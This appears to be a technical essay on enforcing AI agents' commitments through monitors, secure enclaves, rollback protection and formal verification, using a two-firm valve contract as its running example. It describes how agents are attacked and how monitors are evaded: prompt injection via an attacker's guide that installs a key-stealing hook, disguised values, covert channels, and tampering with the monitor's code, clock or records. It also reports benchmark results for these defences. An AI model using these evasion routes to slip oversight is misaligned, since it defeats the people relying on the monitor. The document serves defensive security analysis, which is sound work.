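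The paper reports results from two sets of recorded coding-agent runs. *Tether* blocked all 344 attacks in scope and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7%. Searches and similar commands that opened protected files caused 17 of the false alarms. Claude Code's Auto Mode, a monitor based on a language model, caught 91.6% of the same attacks with its default rules and missed attacks hidden inside scripts.

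The perfect score applies only to in-scope attacks. The scope excludes background processes and database operations, which the prototype can block but not follow in detail. It also excludes attacks whose harm lies entirely in the content, such as malicious code written into a file that the agent may edit. Such content-based attacks made up 28.2% of the out-of-scope runs in one set and 22.1% in the other, and the paper argues that no formal monitor could handle them. An order for the wrong goods, sent to a permitted address, would be an attack of this kind.

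The prototype also decrypts secure web traffic only for the imitation servers in its tests. On a real network, it would detect that A's agent had contacted a distributor, but not whether the agent had ordered valves or gloves.

### Kairos: a monitor at the isolation boundary

Kairos, the system that Hempel and colleagues built for coding agents, runs the agent's software, its tools and every process it starts in a small virtual machine with its own operating system kernel. Three channels lead out of the machine: one for files, one for the network, and the terminal through which a user sets the task and receives the answer. A tool call, a typed command and a script the agent wrote all reach the boundary as the same file operation or network request, so the monitor doesn't need to detect which of them the agent used.

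Confinement in Kairos consists of three guarantees:

1. The agent can affect the world outside the machine only through the monitor.
2. Until the monitor releases an effect, it remains possible to undo it.
3. If the monitor refuses an effect, nobody outside ever observes it.

These guarantees hold even if the agent is hostile, and whatever the monitor decides. They assume that the three channels are the only ones, that the company hosting the model does not collude with an attacker, and that the host computer and the monitor are trustworthy and correct. The first assumption is easy to get wrong. In 2026, agents reached real systems from test environments that their operators had thought were closed.

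#### Deciding what to release

The guarantees give the monitor control over every effect, but they do not ensure that it releases the right ones. Hempel and colleagues call releasing the right effects "authorization", and they measure it because they cannot guarantee it.

The operator writes a policy that lists trusted sources, sensitive data and the destinations that may receive it. For each effect, the monitor asks three questions in order:

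1. Does an explicit rule forbid the effect? If so, the monitor refuses it.
2. Do the values that steer the effect, such as the recipient of a payment, come from a trusted source?
3. May the data in the effect go to this destination?

The monitor releases the effect if the answers to the second and third questions are both yes, and otherwise defers the decision. It treats a value as trusted if the agent received the same value, ignoring capitalization and spaces, from a trusted source. An agent that deliberately disguises values can defeat the policy's checks on data, so against such an agent only the confinement guarantees hold.

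With deferral, the agent carries on while the monitor holds back the effect of its action. The monitor stores a changed file in a private copy, or holds a network request and gives the agent a stand-in reply. Hempel and colleagues give the example of an agent that follows an attacker's online guide and installs a hook, a script that runs whenever somebody saves a version of the code. Many legitimate projects use hooks, so the monitor defers. When the agent later saves a version, the hook runs and tries to send the user's private key to the attacker. The policy blocks the request, and the attempt reveals the hook's purpose. A "decision oracle", which can be a person but was another language model in the tests, then discards the hook.

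Like an edit automaton, Kairos can hold actions back and release them later, unless the agent needs the true answer to continue. When the agent fetches a web page, for example, the oracle has to decide on a deferred request before the request goes out.

#### Results

The main test used AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides hostile instructions in the data of simulated applications. It has 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, Kairos reduced the share of successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 85.1% of its tasks with Kairos and 82.7% without any defence.

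In a strict setting, the monitor refused everything it could not approve under the policy. Attack success stayed about the same, but the agent completed only 42.7% of its tasks. Deferral and the oracle therefore doubled the agent's task completion without a measurable loss of security. On a different benchmark with a weaker model, an attacker that rewrote its instructions over six rounds succeeded in 8.8% of attacks, compared with 52.4% without a defence. The successful attacks exploited tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document. Hempel and colleagues ran each configuration once.

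These percentages measure authorization and provide little evidence about the boundary. The benchmarks simulate their tools in memory, so there was no virtual machine to guard, and an adapter turned each simulated tool call into an event for the monitor. The monitor therefore received named tools and labelled arguments, which are more informative than the file operations and web requests of a real deployment. Hempel and colleagues call this difference the semantic gap, and note that a policy at the real boundary can express only some of the rules available at the tool layer. On the real mechanism, they measured a delay of about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 per network request, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to choose its next step.

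For the valve contract, B should want the exclusivity written as an explicit rule, because the oracle can never overturn a refusal based on one. Hempel and colleagues left such rules out of their tests so that knowing the attacks in advance would not inflate the results. B should also prefer the strict setting, because the oracle reads untrusted content, which at A might include a rival's sales emails, and because excessive refusals mostly hurt A. A would prefer deferral.

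Saltzer and Schroeder advised basing decisions on permission, with refusal as the default. A rule that permits valve orders only to B would block an order to a firm founded last week, which a list of forbidden valve makers would miss. But A's agent also buys paper and gloves, perhaps from a distributor that stocks valves too, so the monitor still has to recognise which orders are for valves.

#### The exclusions

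Several exclusions that are reasonable for Kairos are serious problems for a commitment. Kairos is meant to protect a user from an attacker who has planted instructions in the agent's data, and it assumes that this user also writes the policy, but in a commitment B needs protection from the user.

Kairos does not block the agent's answer to the user. An answer such as "a rival sells the same valve at 45 euros; here is the number" is harmless by the monitor's own standard, but a buyer at A can use it to order from the rival. In its original setting, Kairos protects the person reading the answer, whereas B needs protection from that reader, who is the person most likely to break the promise.

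A covert channel hides a message in permitted behaviour, such as the timing or order of requests. Even a channel that carries one bit an hour, which is too slow for stealing a customer database, could signal "buy elsewhere" to somebody at A who has agreed on the code beforehand. A would seldom need a covert channel while it can talk to its agent openly through the terminal, but it would have reason to use one if a monitor screened the agent's answers.

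Kairos decrypts and logs traffic to the model provider, the company that hosts the model, before releasing it. This is sensible if the provider is independent. If A chooses the provider, or runs the model on its own server outside the boundary, that provider or server can receive an order disguised as a question to the model and pass it on. Hempel and colleagues point out that running the model inside the isolated environment removes the need to assume the provider is independent, which gives B good reason to ask for this arrangement.

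**Availability.** The guarantees don't require the monitor to keep working, but the payment clause does.

### Credentials at the resource

*Sovereign Execution Broker* moves the check to the point where a change takes effect. It deals with agents that make changes to a firm's cloud infrastructure, such as opening firewall ports or restarting services. A separate service first approves the agent's proposal and signs a certificate. The broker then checks that the certificate matches the request and has not been revoked or used, and obtains a temporary credential for that operation alone. The credential lasts 60 seconds on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, and 900 seconds on Amazon's cloud, the shortest period Amazon allows.

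The broker controls every route to the protected resource only if the cloud platform rejects direct requests from everything else, including agents, ordinary services and developers' workstations. An employee who tries to bypass the broker then has no other way to make a change. *Sovereign Execution Broker* proves that an agent cannot make an uncertified change, but the proof assumes that the platform rejects these requests. The design also relies on the platform's permission system.

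Little meaning is lost when the request passes through the broker, because the broker compares the exact operation and its parameters with the certificate. The temporary credential is less precise, since a cloud platform may be able to limit it to one firewall but not to one port on that firewall. In such cases the request must go through a proxy that reads the details, and if no available mechanism can enforce a limit, the broker issues no credential. Similarly, A's bank might restrict a key to certain payees, but it is unlikely to offer a key that blocks only payments for valves.

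The developers tested nine kinds of fault and attack, including reused certificates and altered requests, with 1,000 cases of each, and the broker blocked every case. But all nine tested the broker's own checks. None involved an employee using another credential directly on the platform, the route that would concern B most. The broker added a median of 28 milliseconds to a change on Kubernetes and 137 milliseconds on Amazon's cloud, delays that would not matter for a valve order.

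The design also keeps a "break-glass" route for emergencies, which lets authorised staff make changes if the normal path fails. The staff use separate credentials and every override leaves a record, but the proof does not cover this route. A firm would be reckless to run its infrastructure without one, but for B it is another override that A could use to break its promise. A could offer to require a second key for this route, held by B or someone B trusts, though this would slow the response in a real emergency.

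The O'Hara problem also arises with banks. Suppose the wrapper holds the only key to A's account, and A's directors take their identity papers to the bank and ask for a new one. An ordinary bank will probably give it to them, because the account belongs to A. The wrapper's custody of the key therefore binds A only if the bank has agreed beforehand to refuse such a request.

### An account without an owner's password

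In an October 2024 experiment, the AI company Nous Research and Teleport, a group working on secure hardware, ran an AI agent in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator cannot read. The agent had an account on the social network X. Software in the enclave changed the passwords for the account and its linked email address so that the developers could no longer log in and post in the agent's name.

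The email password mattered as much as the account password, since anyone who can read the linked email can usually reset the account's password. If the developers had kept it, they could probably have regained control of the account. X could still suspend the account or give it to somebody else, regardless of who held the passwords. Custody of the passwords therefore shut out the developers but still depended on X, much as a wrapper's custody of A's money depends on the bank.

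Locking out the owner is not enough to create a commitment. The lockout gave readers reason to believe that the developers were not writing the posts, but it did not restrict what the agent could write. If A's agent held the bank key and A were locked out, A could not divert the money, but the agent could still spend it on packaging. The monitor must hold the key and release it only for actions the contract allows.

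### Routes that no key controls

Keys cannot stop a buyer from telephoning another valve maker. Saltzer and Schroeder discuss a fallback, "compromise recording", which reveals a breach instead of preventing it. Their example is a flimsy filing cabinet with an unbreakable padlock. A thief can get in, but only by damaging the cabinet, and its next user will notice. They thought compromise recording had limited use in computers, because a clever intruder can erase the traces.

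Valves are easier to trace than data because they arrive on a lorry, take up shelf space and generate invoices. B could ask for the right to inspect A's stores and purchase records until 31 March, and for a deposit that the wrapper holds in custody and releases to B if an inspection finds a rival's valves. This turns the prohibition into a duty to pay, which is better suited to custody.

The inspections need not be very reliable. Suppose B puts the chance that A keeps the promise at only 0.3, the deposit is 30,000 euros, and an inspector would discover a breach half the time. B's expected profit is then

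0.3 × 80,000 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 30,000 − 30,000 = 4,500 euros,

compared with a loss of 6,000 without the deposit. This leaves out the cost of the inspections, and also the likelihood that A would think twice about breaking a promise that might cost it 30,000 euros. Somebody must still decide whether the valves on the shelf came from a rival, and the wrapper must receive that decision in a form it can trust.

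## Tamper-proofness when the owner is an adversary

Custody of the bank key binds A only while A cannot rewrite the program that holds the key or change anything else the monitor relies on. A could interfere with the monitor in six places.

| What A tampers with | What A gains |
|---|---|
| Code | A monitor that approves every order |
| Rules | A rival on the list of permitted valve suppliers |
| Keys | A copy of the bank key, and with it B's 10,000 euros |
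| Stored state | No record that B has delivered |
| Clock | An exclusivity that ends early |
| Path from check to action | An approved order to B that goes to a rival instead |

The keys have to stay secret from A. A may read the other five as long as it cannot change them. Protecting only some of the six achieves little. For example, if A can set the monitor's clock, it can end the exclusivity whenever it likes, even if the monitor's code is flawless.

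### Administrator rights and a screwdriver

An ordinary operating system gives each running program its own memory, so an agent cannot write to a monitor that runs separately under another user account. A hypervisor, software that divides one physical computer into several virtual machines, can also stop the agent and separates it further from the monitor.

Neither stops A, because A administers both. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that a conventional hypervisor can read and write all the memory of the virtual machines it runs. A's administrator could pause the monitor, change the name of the permitted supplier in its memory and resume it. A could install software that denies its administrator this power, but the administrator could remove it. Somebody with physical access could also take out the disk and edit the rules on another computer. Encrypting the disk prevents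 this only if A can't reach the decryption key.

### A host that A does not run

The most familiar remedy is to move the wrapper to another firm's computers. Large cloud companies guard their buildings well. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, lists armed guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance at Google's data centres. It also notes that governments can compel a cloud company to hand over data secretly, though few will want data about valves.

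A can regain administrator rights through the customer account with the host company. Whoever controls that account can usually replace the program, restore an old backup or delete the machine. The account should therefore belong to somebody independent, or the host should agree to make no changes without B's consent. B then has to trust the host company, any of its staff with access to the machine, and the account holder.

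### Enclaves and confidential virtual machines

Secure enclaves reduce how much B has to trust the host. Intel's SGX protects part of a program, while AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect a whole virtual machine, known as a confidential virtual machine. Both kinds are trusted execution environments (TEEs). *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) proposes using such hardware to make AI agents' commitments credible. It lists three properties of the hardware: outsiders can't read the contents, can't tamper with them, and can verify which code is running.

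Asad and colleagues describe how SEV-SNP does this. A small security processor on the chip creates an encryption key for each virtual machine, and the hypervisor never receives it. The chip encrypts data when writing it to the memory modules and decrypts it when reading it back. The chip also checks a hardware table of who owns each page of memory on every relevant access, so the hypervisor cannot swap in a different page, or an older version of the same page, undetected.

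Remote attestation lets B check from a distance what software the machine is running. When the virtual machine starts, the security processor computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the software it loads. It puts the hash in a report and signs it with a key derived from secrets that the manufacturer built into the chip. B checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates and compares the hash with that of the monitor A promised to run. Anyone who obtains a valid signing key can sign a report about a monitor that isn't running, so B has to trust the chip maker to protect its keys and to certify only genuine chips. The chip maker may also hold copies of the chips' secrets. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Intel employees, states that Intel stores a copy of the root key from which each processor's attestation key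 derives.

Attestation can also fail without any lapse at the chip maker. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the root secret from AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors using software alone. Anyone who controls the host can do the same and then forge reports for any firmware version, including versions AMD issued to fix earlier flaws. B would be wise to reject reports from that generation.

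Even a genuine report shows only which software the machine started with. Designers built confidential virtual machines for customers who distrust the cloud company, and in the valve contract A may be the customer. If the monitor's software includes an administrator login for A, A can edit the monitor despite the hardware's protection. B must make sure that the software has no such login and accepts no new rules without B's signature.

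#### What the protection leaves out

AMD's threat model, as Asad and colleagues set it out, excludes several kinds of attack:

- The host may refuse to run the virtual machine, starve it of resources or terminate it.
- The host may learn secrets from side channels, such as the timing of operations.
- An attacker may exploit bugs in the protected software itself.
- Somebody with physical possession may attack the running hardware.
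- An attacker may compromise AMD's manufacturing or firmware.

The first exclusion undermines the payment clause, since whoever runs the host can switch the wrapper off an hour after delivery. The fourth matters if the machine is in A's building. Asad and colleagues point out that the same company usually owns the hardware and runs the hypervisor. Under the model, the company is trusted as the hardware owner but not as the hypervisor operator. This makes sense for a cloud company with a reputation to lose, but A has a motive to cheat in both roles.

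### Attacks on the memory bus

The first version of SGX, for personal computers, offered stronger protection than the server version. According to *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019), it trusted only the processor package and treated the memory modules as possibly compromised. The processor checked that nobody had altered the data in memory or replaced it with an older version. These checks took extra memory and time, which became too much of a burden on large servers, so Intel dropped them there. Johnson and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in 2021, write that server SGX still protects against software attacks, but against an attacker with physical access it offers only limited secrecy and no protection from altered or replayed data.

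The encryption on these servers is also deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. An observer can therefore tell when data repeats, and can sometimes work out a secret from the repetitions. In 2025, researchers showed that these weaknesses could be exploited cheaply with an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and the motherboard.

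| Attack | Made public | Systems | Reported cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | September 2025 | SGX with DDR4 memory | Under 1,000 dollars | Forged attestation reports |
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Under 50 euros | Access to protected memory, and replay of old data |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 memory | Under 1,000 dollars | Forged Intel attestation reports, and secret keys from an AMD virtual machine |

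Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) say in *TEE.fail* that earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at around 170,000 dollars. They built theirs from second-hand equipment, using tweezers and simple soldering irons, and extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines with full trusted status. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) explains that the attack also requires control of the operating system's kernel. A burglar would find that control hard to get, but A already controls both the kernel and the building.

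Battering RAM is a device from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham. The Hacker News (2025) quotes its developers as saying that it turns malicious later, "with just a flip of a switch". If B charges 50 euros a valve and a rival charges 45, the 5-euro difference covers the price of a 50-euro device after ten valves, excluding labour and legal risk.

#### The vendors' response

Intel treats WireTap and Battering RAM as outside the protection it offers and does not plan to list them in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It took the same view of TEE.fail. AMD announces no fix for TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) because it considers physical attacks out of scope. Intel says that an integrity mode on some newer processors adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. But Chuang and colleagues expect interposers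 to keep working for the foreseeable future, because Intel told them that no update could change the encryption engine in current processors.

These responses are consistent with the vendors' earlier statements that physical attackers were out of scope, but people had used the hardware to avoid trusting its operator. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated their attack on BuilderNet, a system for assembling blocks of transactions on the Ethereum blockchain, and found that a dishonest operator could use it to profit unnoticed. Flashbots, which develops BuilderNet, replied that the researchers had used a laboratory copy and that its real system was unaffected. Its *T-time attack analysis* (2025), about a different attack, explains that Flashbots runs its products at cloud companies that it trusts not to act maliciously. That is a reasonable defence of BuilderNet, but it puts the cloud companies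 back into the trusted base, and confidential computing was supposed to remove them.

#### Who has the machine?

If the enclave is safe only in a guarded building, B needs to know where it is. Standard attestation doesn't show this. The Ritual engineer's review explains that a TDX report from Google's cloud looks the same as one from a basement, because Google does not sign a statement that it has the machine. Microsoft and Amazon do sign such statements. Amazon's Nitro system has no memory encryption, so its customers rely on Amazon for the isolation as well as the signature.

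Intel has published a specification that would let any hosting company sign for the processors it controls, but the tools were not yet available when the review appeared. A separate project, Proof of Cloud, sends human witnesses to confirm where a machine is. *TEE Anchor* (2026) also proposes endorsement by organisations as an answer to physical attacks. According to the review, every blockchain network that published a response to the 2025 attacks either already restricted who could run its machines or began to do so.

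For B, an enclave in an independent data centre is considerably better than one in A's server room, because A would need inside help to attack it. KU Leuven mentions maintenance staff as one possible route and warns that the attack leaves no trace. According to the review, the attack would be hard to keep secret because several people would have to know about it.

Suppose, as before, that A has a 0.7 chance of wanting to switch suppliers, and count only attacks on the monitor. If the monitor runs on A's ordinary server, B might put A's chance of tampering successfully at 0.95, so the promise holds with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.335, below the threshold of 0.375. Tampering with an enclave in A's building requires some skill with electronics and a deliberate fraud. If that lowers A's chance of success to 0.5, the probability that the promise holds rises to 0.65 and B invests. If the enclave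 is in a guarded data centre, A's chance of success might be 0.1, and the promise then holds with probability 0.93. An enclave that A could break may therefore still be good enough for valves, but it would be a poor choice for a promise worth millions.

### Sealed hardware

Another way to deal with interposers is to put the memory where nobody can reach it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes enclosing an AI chip, its memory and a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof case. The guarantee processor sits between the chip and the outside world, where it can inspect what goes in and out, sign claims about how the owner uses the chip, and optionally enforce rules. If anyone tampers with the case, the guarantee processor wipes its secret keys. It could also disable the chip permanently by blowing microscopic fuses.

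Petrie and colleagues designed the system for governments, which might use it to show each other that they are respecting a limit on the computing power used to train AI models. The device's case would therefore have to withstand tampering by a state's engineers. Under the proposal, anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states could control the rules. For example, a device at firm A could require signatures from both A and B before it accepts a change to the rules.

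B would have to trust the designers, the factory and everyone who handles the device on its way to A. Petrie and colleagues want anyone to be able to audit the design, and the supply chain to be monitored to the satisfaction of all parties. The device might also require a firmware update about every three months and stop working without it. This keeps security fixes current, but whoever issues the updates can change the monitor, or shut it down by withholding them. Nobody has built the full system yet, but Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible. They expect early versions to compromise on security.

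The response to tampering enforces prohibitions better than duties. Suppose the device holds the bank key and A drills into the case an hour before payment is due. The device wipes the key, as it should, and B doesn't get paid. A could also block the payment by unplugging the device. The parties therefore need to agree beforehand what happens if the wrapper stops responding. For example, the bank could reserve the 10,000 euros and pay it to B after a fixed date unless the wrapper reports that B never delivered.

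### Replicated execution

A blockchain protects a program by running it on many computers with different owners and accepting a result only when enough of them agree on it. A can rewrite the copy on its own machine, but the other computers will ignore the altered copy's results. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) recommends studying such systems as commitment devices for AI agents, partly because people have already attacked them with large sums at stake.

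One weakness is the block producer, the operator who decides which transactions go into the next block and in what order. A block producer sees other people's transactions before they take effect and can profit by inserting its own just before or after them. Suppose A forfeits a deposit if its payment to B is late. A block producer could help B by holding back A's payment until the deadline has passed, and B might be willing to pay for this. Replication therefore protects the rules from A but gives the block producer some control over when transactions take effect.

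Replication also makes secrets harder to keep. According to the review of enclave networks, each extra operator makes it more likely that somebody notices a false result, but each operator who holds a secret is one more person who can leak it. A wrapper on an ordinary blockchain can't hold a bank key, because every operator would have a copy. It can hold digital tokens, if B will accept them as payment. B's confidential quote would need additional encryption.

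One computer can run the program and supply a mathematical proof that it did so correctly, so others don't have to repeat the work. When Sun and colleagues wrote, this slowed a neural network the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, by a factor of 10 to 20. The valve monitor only compares a few fields, so proving its results would take much less computation than proving the model's. Another approach, which takes less computation, is to accept results provisionally and punish anyone caught cheating. This was more common at the time, but Sun and colleagues warn that it is inadequate where a rare deception pays extremely well, and cite an incident that cost 20 million dollars.

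The table compares the options.

| Where the monitor runs | Whom B has to trust | What A can still try |
|---|---|---|
| A's server | A | Anything in the table of six targets |
| Another firm's server | The host's administrators and whoever controls the account | Persuade or bribe one of them |
| Enclave in A's building | The chip maker, and A not to open the machine | Attack the memory bus, or pull the plug |
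| Enclave in another firm's data centre | The chip maker, and the host's physical security and uptime | Bribe a technician |
| Sealed hardware | The designers, factory, supply chain and issuer of updates | Destroy the device |
| Blockchain | Enough of the operators, and the block producers | Bribe a block producer |

In every row, B also depends on true inputs, because a tamper-proof monitor acts on a false delivery report just as it would on a true one.

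### Rollback

A can cheat a monitor without altering a single byte of it, by restoring an old copy of its records. Suppose A has also promised to spend at most 10,000 euros from a certain account before B delivers. The monitor adds up the payments. After a few weeks it has recorded 9,000 euros, so only 1,000 remain. A's administrator then restores last week's backup, in which the total is 2,000. The monitor allows another 8,000 euros, and A has spent

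9,000 + 8,000 = 17,000 euros.

If A restores the same backup again, it can spend a further 8,000.

Encryption and signatures don't prevent the owner from restoring an old backup, because the monitor wrote the backup and every signature in it is valid. SEV-SNP detects a hypervisor that replays old data in working memory, but that protection doesn't cover disks. *CVM-Store* (2026), a storage system for confidential virtual machines, starts from the observation that these machines have no counter of their own for detecting an old disk.

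Rollback is a danger wherever the monitor's records make it stricter over time. Under the payment clause, restoring a copy from before the delivery would remove the record of A's debt to B. Likewise, if A must not message rivals once its agent has opened B's quote, restoring a copy from the day before would lift the ban. Rollback doesn't help A with the exclusivity clause, because that automaton starts in "Exclusive" and can only move to "Free", so an old copy is never more lenient than the current one.

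Schlegel and Sun's main idea, agents that commit to forgetting information, is vulnerable in the same way. For instance, A's agent could inspect B's confidential quote and delete it if the two sides reach no deal. Deletion could stop A from using the quote in other negotiations, which a monitor alone cannot do. But the commitment depends on the program running exactly once. If A can restart it from a copy made before the deletion, the agent has the quote again.

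#### Monotonic counters

The usual defence is a monotonic counter, a number that can go up but never down. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) describes how it works with enclaves. Whenever the program saves its records, it increases the counter and stores the new value with them as a version number. Suppose the counter was at 41 when A's monitor saved the 2,000 euro total, and is at 57 now. If A restores that backup, the monitor finds that its version number doesn't match the counter, and stops.

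A legitimate move to another computer complicates this because a hardware counter stays in the old machine. The system in that paper transfers the counter's value as an offset that the new machine adds to its own counter, and it stops the program if the value does not load correctly. Without such a step, A could reset the count by moving the monitor to a new server.

The counter has to be somewhere A can't reset it. *CVM-Store* lets the operator choose between a nearby SGX enclave and a remote service. An enclave in A's server room is vulnerable to the physical attacks above, so B should prefer a remote service run by someone B trusts.

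Contacting that service for every change is slow, so *CVM-Store* groups changes into batches called epochs. In its safer mode, new changes wait until the service has confirmed the previous epoch, and a crash loses at most one epoch. In the faster mode, a crash can lose two. If A can fit 1,500 euros of payments into an epoch, it could use a crash to erase the monitor's record of 1,500 euros in the safer mode and 3,000 in the faster one. The monitor can prevent this by sending each payment only after the service has confirmed its record, but then a lost connection stops payments, including the one to B.

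Firms also have honest reasons to restore old data, such as a failed disk or a faulty update. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) therefore aims to make rollback secure and auditable. For the valve contract, B could insist on approving any restoration.

A simpler way to enforce a spending limit is to put exactly 10,000 euros in an account in the wrapper's custody. The bank balance then tracks how much is left, and A cannot recover spent money by restoring the monitor's records.

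### The clock

If the monitor takes the date from A's computer, A can easily falsify it. On 3 March, A sets the clock to 1 April, and the monitor approves an order to the rival at 45 euros because the exclusivity appears to have ended. For the payment clause, A would stop the clock instead. If the valves arrive at 14:00 on 3 March and A stops the clock an hour later, the 24 hours never run out. A monotonic counter doesn't help, because it counts events rather than elapsed time.

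Enclaves do not fully solve the problem, because whoever controls the hypervisor decides when the protected program runs. They could pause the monitor before a deadline and resume it afterward.

The monitor can instead ask an outside time service for a signed statement of the time. A can delay or block the statement but cannot forge it. If the statement gives a time of noon on 1 April, it is at least noon on 1 April when the monitor reads it, however long A has delayed it. The monitor stays in "Exclusive" until it receives a signed time after 31 March, so A can only prolong its own obligation by interfering. B has to add the time service to the trusted base, and could ask for statements from two independent services in case one is wrong or bribable.

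For the payment, the same interference helps A, who can hold up the statements to keep the monitor from learning that the deadline is near. The monitor could avoid having to track the deadline by paying as soon as it learns of the delivery, but A can hold up that news too. It is safer to have the deadline tracked by someone A cannot disconnect, such as the bank that has reserved the money.

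## Small enough to verify

Protecting the monitor from tampering doesn't help B if the monitor's programmers made a mistake. The exclusivity should lapse when B quotes above 50 euros, but suppose a programmer wrote the condition as "50 or more". If B quotes exactly 50, the monitor moves to "Free" and A may order from a rival. Tests with quotes of 48 and 52 euros would not reveal the error. Anderson wanted the checking mechanism to be small enough to analyze completely, so that somebody could rule out errors like this one.

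### What a proof establishes

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification, usually with a computer checking the proof. Unlike tests, which cover only the inputs somebody thought of, a proof covers every input the specification allows. The specification for the valve monitor might require that it release valve orders only to B while the automaton is in "Exclusive", and that it move to "Free" only after B quotes more than 50 euros or 31 March ends. An attempt to prove that the faulty program meets this specification would fail at a quote of exactly 50 euros.

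If somebody also wrote "50 or more" in the specification, the proof would succeed and B would still be exposed. The proof also depends on assumptions about the compiler, the processor and the interfaces. If B's system sends prices in cents and the monitor reads them as euros, it treats a quote of 48 euros as 4,800 euros and ends the exclusivity, even though it follows its specification.

Proofs suit parties who distrust each other. B can run the proof checker on its own computer, so it doesn't have to trust A's programmers or whoever wrote the proof. B still has to understand the specification and confirm through attestation that A's machine runs the verified program.

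### The seL4 microkernel

The standard example of verified systems software is seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the core of an operating system cut down to a few functions, such as keeping programs apart and passing messages between them. In 2009, seL4's developers completed a proof that its C code always follows an abstract specification. According to Klein (2009), the proof rules out crashes and unsafe operations and makes the kernel's behaviour predictable in every situation.

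Verifying the kernel took a lot of work. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, in 2009 the developers verified 7,500 of its 8,700 lines of C with 200,000 lines of proof, or about 27 for each line verified. The whole project took about 25 person-years. Klein, in *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*, puts the verification of the kernel itself at about twelve.

The verified kernel for 64-bit RISC-V processors now has about 10,000 lines, according to seL4's *Frequently Asked Questions*. seL4's *Fact Sheet* puts the proofs, which now also cover secrecy and the compiled program, at 1.3 million lines. It claims that nobody has found a violation of a verified property since 2009, and that the project checks the proofs before accepting any code change. These are the project's own claims, but it publishes the proofs.

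seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out what could still go wrong. Its main assumptions are:

- About 340 lines of assembly code, on ARM processors, are correct.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in the right initial state.
- The hardware works as its formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- Devices that can write directly to memory do not overwrite the kernel.
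- For the secrecy proof only, the model of the hardware includes every channel through which information could leak. The developers know that it leaves out timing.

The list excludes the compiler on some processors, because an automatic tool verifies its output. According to *Which code is verified?*, a discussion on the project's forum, verification of some hardware-specific code stops at a low-level function that the developers assume is correct.

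The assumption about tampering is the hardest for B to accept. If A attaches an interposer to the memory of a machine running seL4, the proof no longer applies to that machine. Verification can't replace the guarded data centre or sealed case, because the proof assumes the protection they provide.

### What the monitor runs on

The valve monitor might need 500 lines of code. At seL4's rate of twelve person-years for 7,500 lines, verifying it would take

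12 × 500 / 7,500 = 0.8 person-years.

The rate from 2009 is only a rough guide. Klein (2017) found that the sizes of the specification, code and proof correlate with the effort, but didn't yet have a final model for estimating it. The 2009 rate may also overstate the effort, because AI systems can now write some proofs.

The 500-line monitor also needs other software to run on, and any of that software that can alter the monitor is part of the trusted base. Heiser (2026) puts mainstream operating systems at tens of millions of lines and cites a rule of thumb of 1 to 3 bugs per 1,000 lines. At that rate, the monitor would have about one bug, and ten million lines of operating system would have 10,000 to 30,000. Most of these would be useless to A, but one that lets an ordinary program take over the operating system would also let that program rewrite the monitor.

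A light hypervisor is much smaller. NOVA, a research hypervisor that Udo Steinberg and Bernhard Kauer presented in 2010, has about 9,000 lines.

| Software beneath the monitor | Lines of code | What B can learn about its correctness |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 | About 10,000 | A computer has checked a proof, subject to the assumptions above |
| Light hypervisor (NOVA) | About 9,000, plus the programs that imitate devices for each virtual machine | It is about the size of seL4, so a similar proof is conceivable |
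| Mainstream operating system | Tens of millions | Testing and experience only |
| Confidential virtual machine | Its firmware and its own operating system, so tens of millions if that is a mainstream one | Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is correct |

The last row qualifies the case for confidential virtual machines. They remove the host's software from the part of the trusted base that protects secrets and rules, but they usually add a complete operating system of their own. A 500-line monitor running on that system still leaves B with a very large trusted base. An SGX enclave protects only part of a program, so it can leave most of the operating system outside the trusted base.

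Gernot Heiser wrote in *seL4 kernel is formally verified*, a post to a developers' mailing list, that verifying any operating system kernel other than a microkernel was out of the question. He added that once the kernel is verified, the other trusted programs become easier to verify, because the kernel controls what they can do to each other. A wrapper on seL4 could therefore run a large, unverified network driver without giving it access to the monitor's memory, if the hardware also stops the network card from writing there.

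### Why the learned policy stays outside

If researchers could prove that A's agent would never try to order from a rival, the monitor would have less to do. But researchers verify neural networks only for much narrower properties. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* and write that neural network verification "remains an open problem" despite significant efforts.

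Each task in the competition consists of a network, a condition on its inputs, a condition on its outputs and a time limit. In one typical task, the tool must either prove that a classifier gives the same answer for every image that differs only slightly from a given one, or find a counterexample. A correct answer adds 10 points and a wrong one subtracts 150, so tools do better not to guess. The time limits for all tasks in a benchmark can total at most six hours.

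The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, calculates bounds on the network's possible outputs. If the bounds are too loose to settle the question, it splits the problem into cases and calculates tighter bounds for each. It can handle transformers, the type of network behind most language models, so the architecture alone doesn't rule out verifying them.

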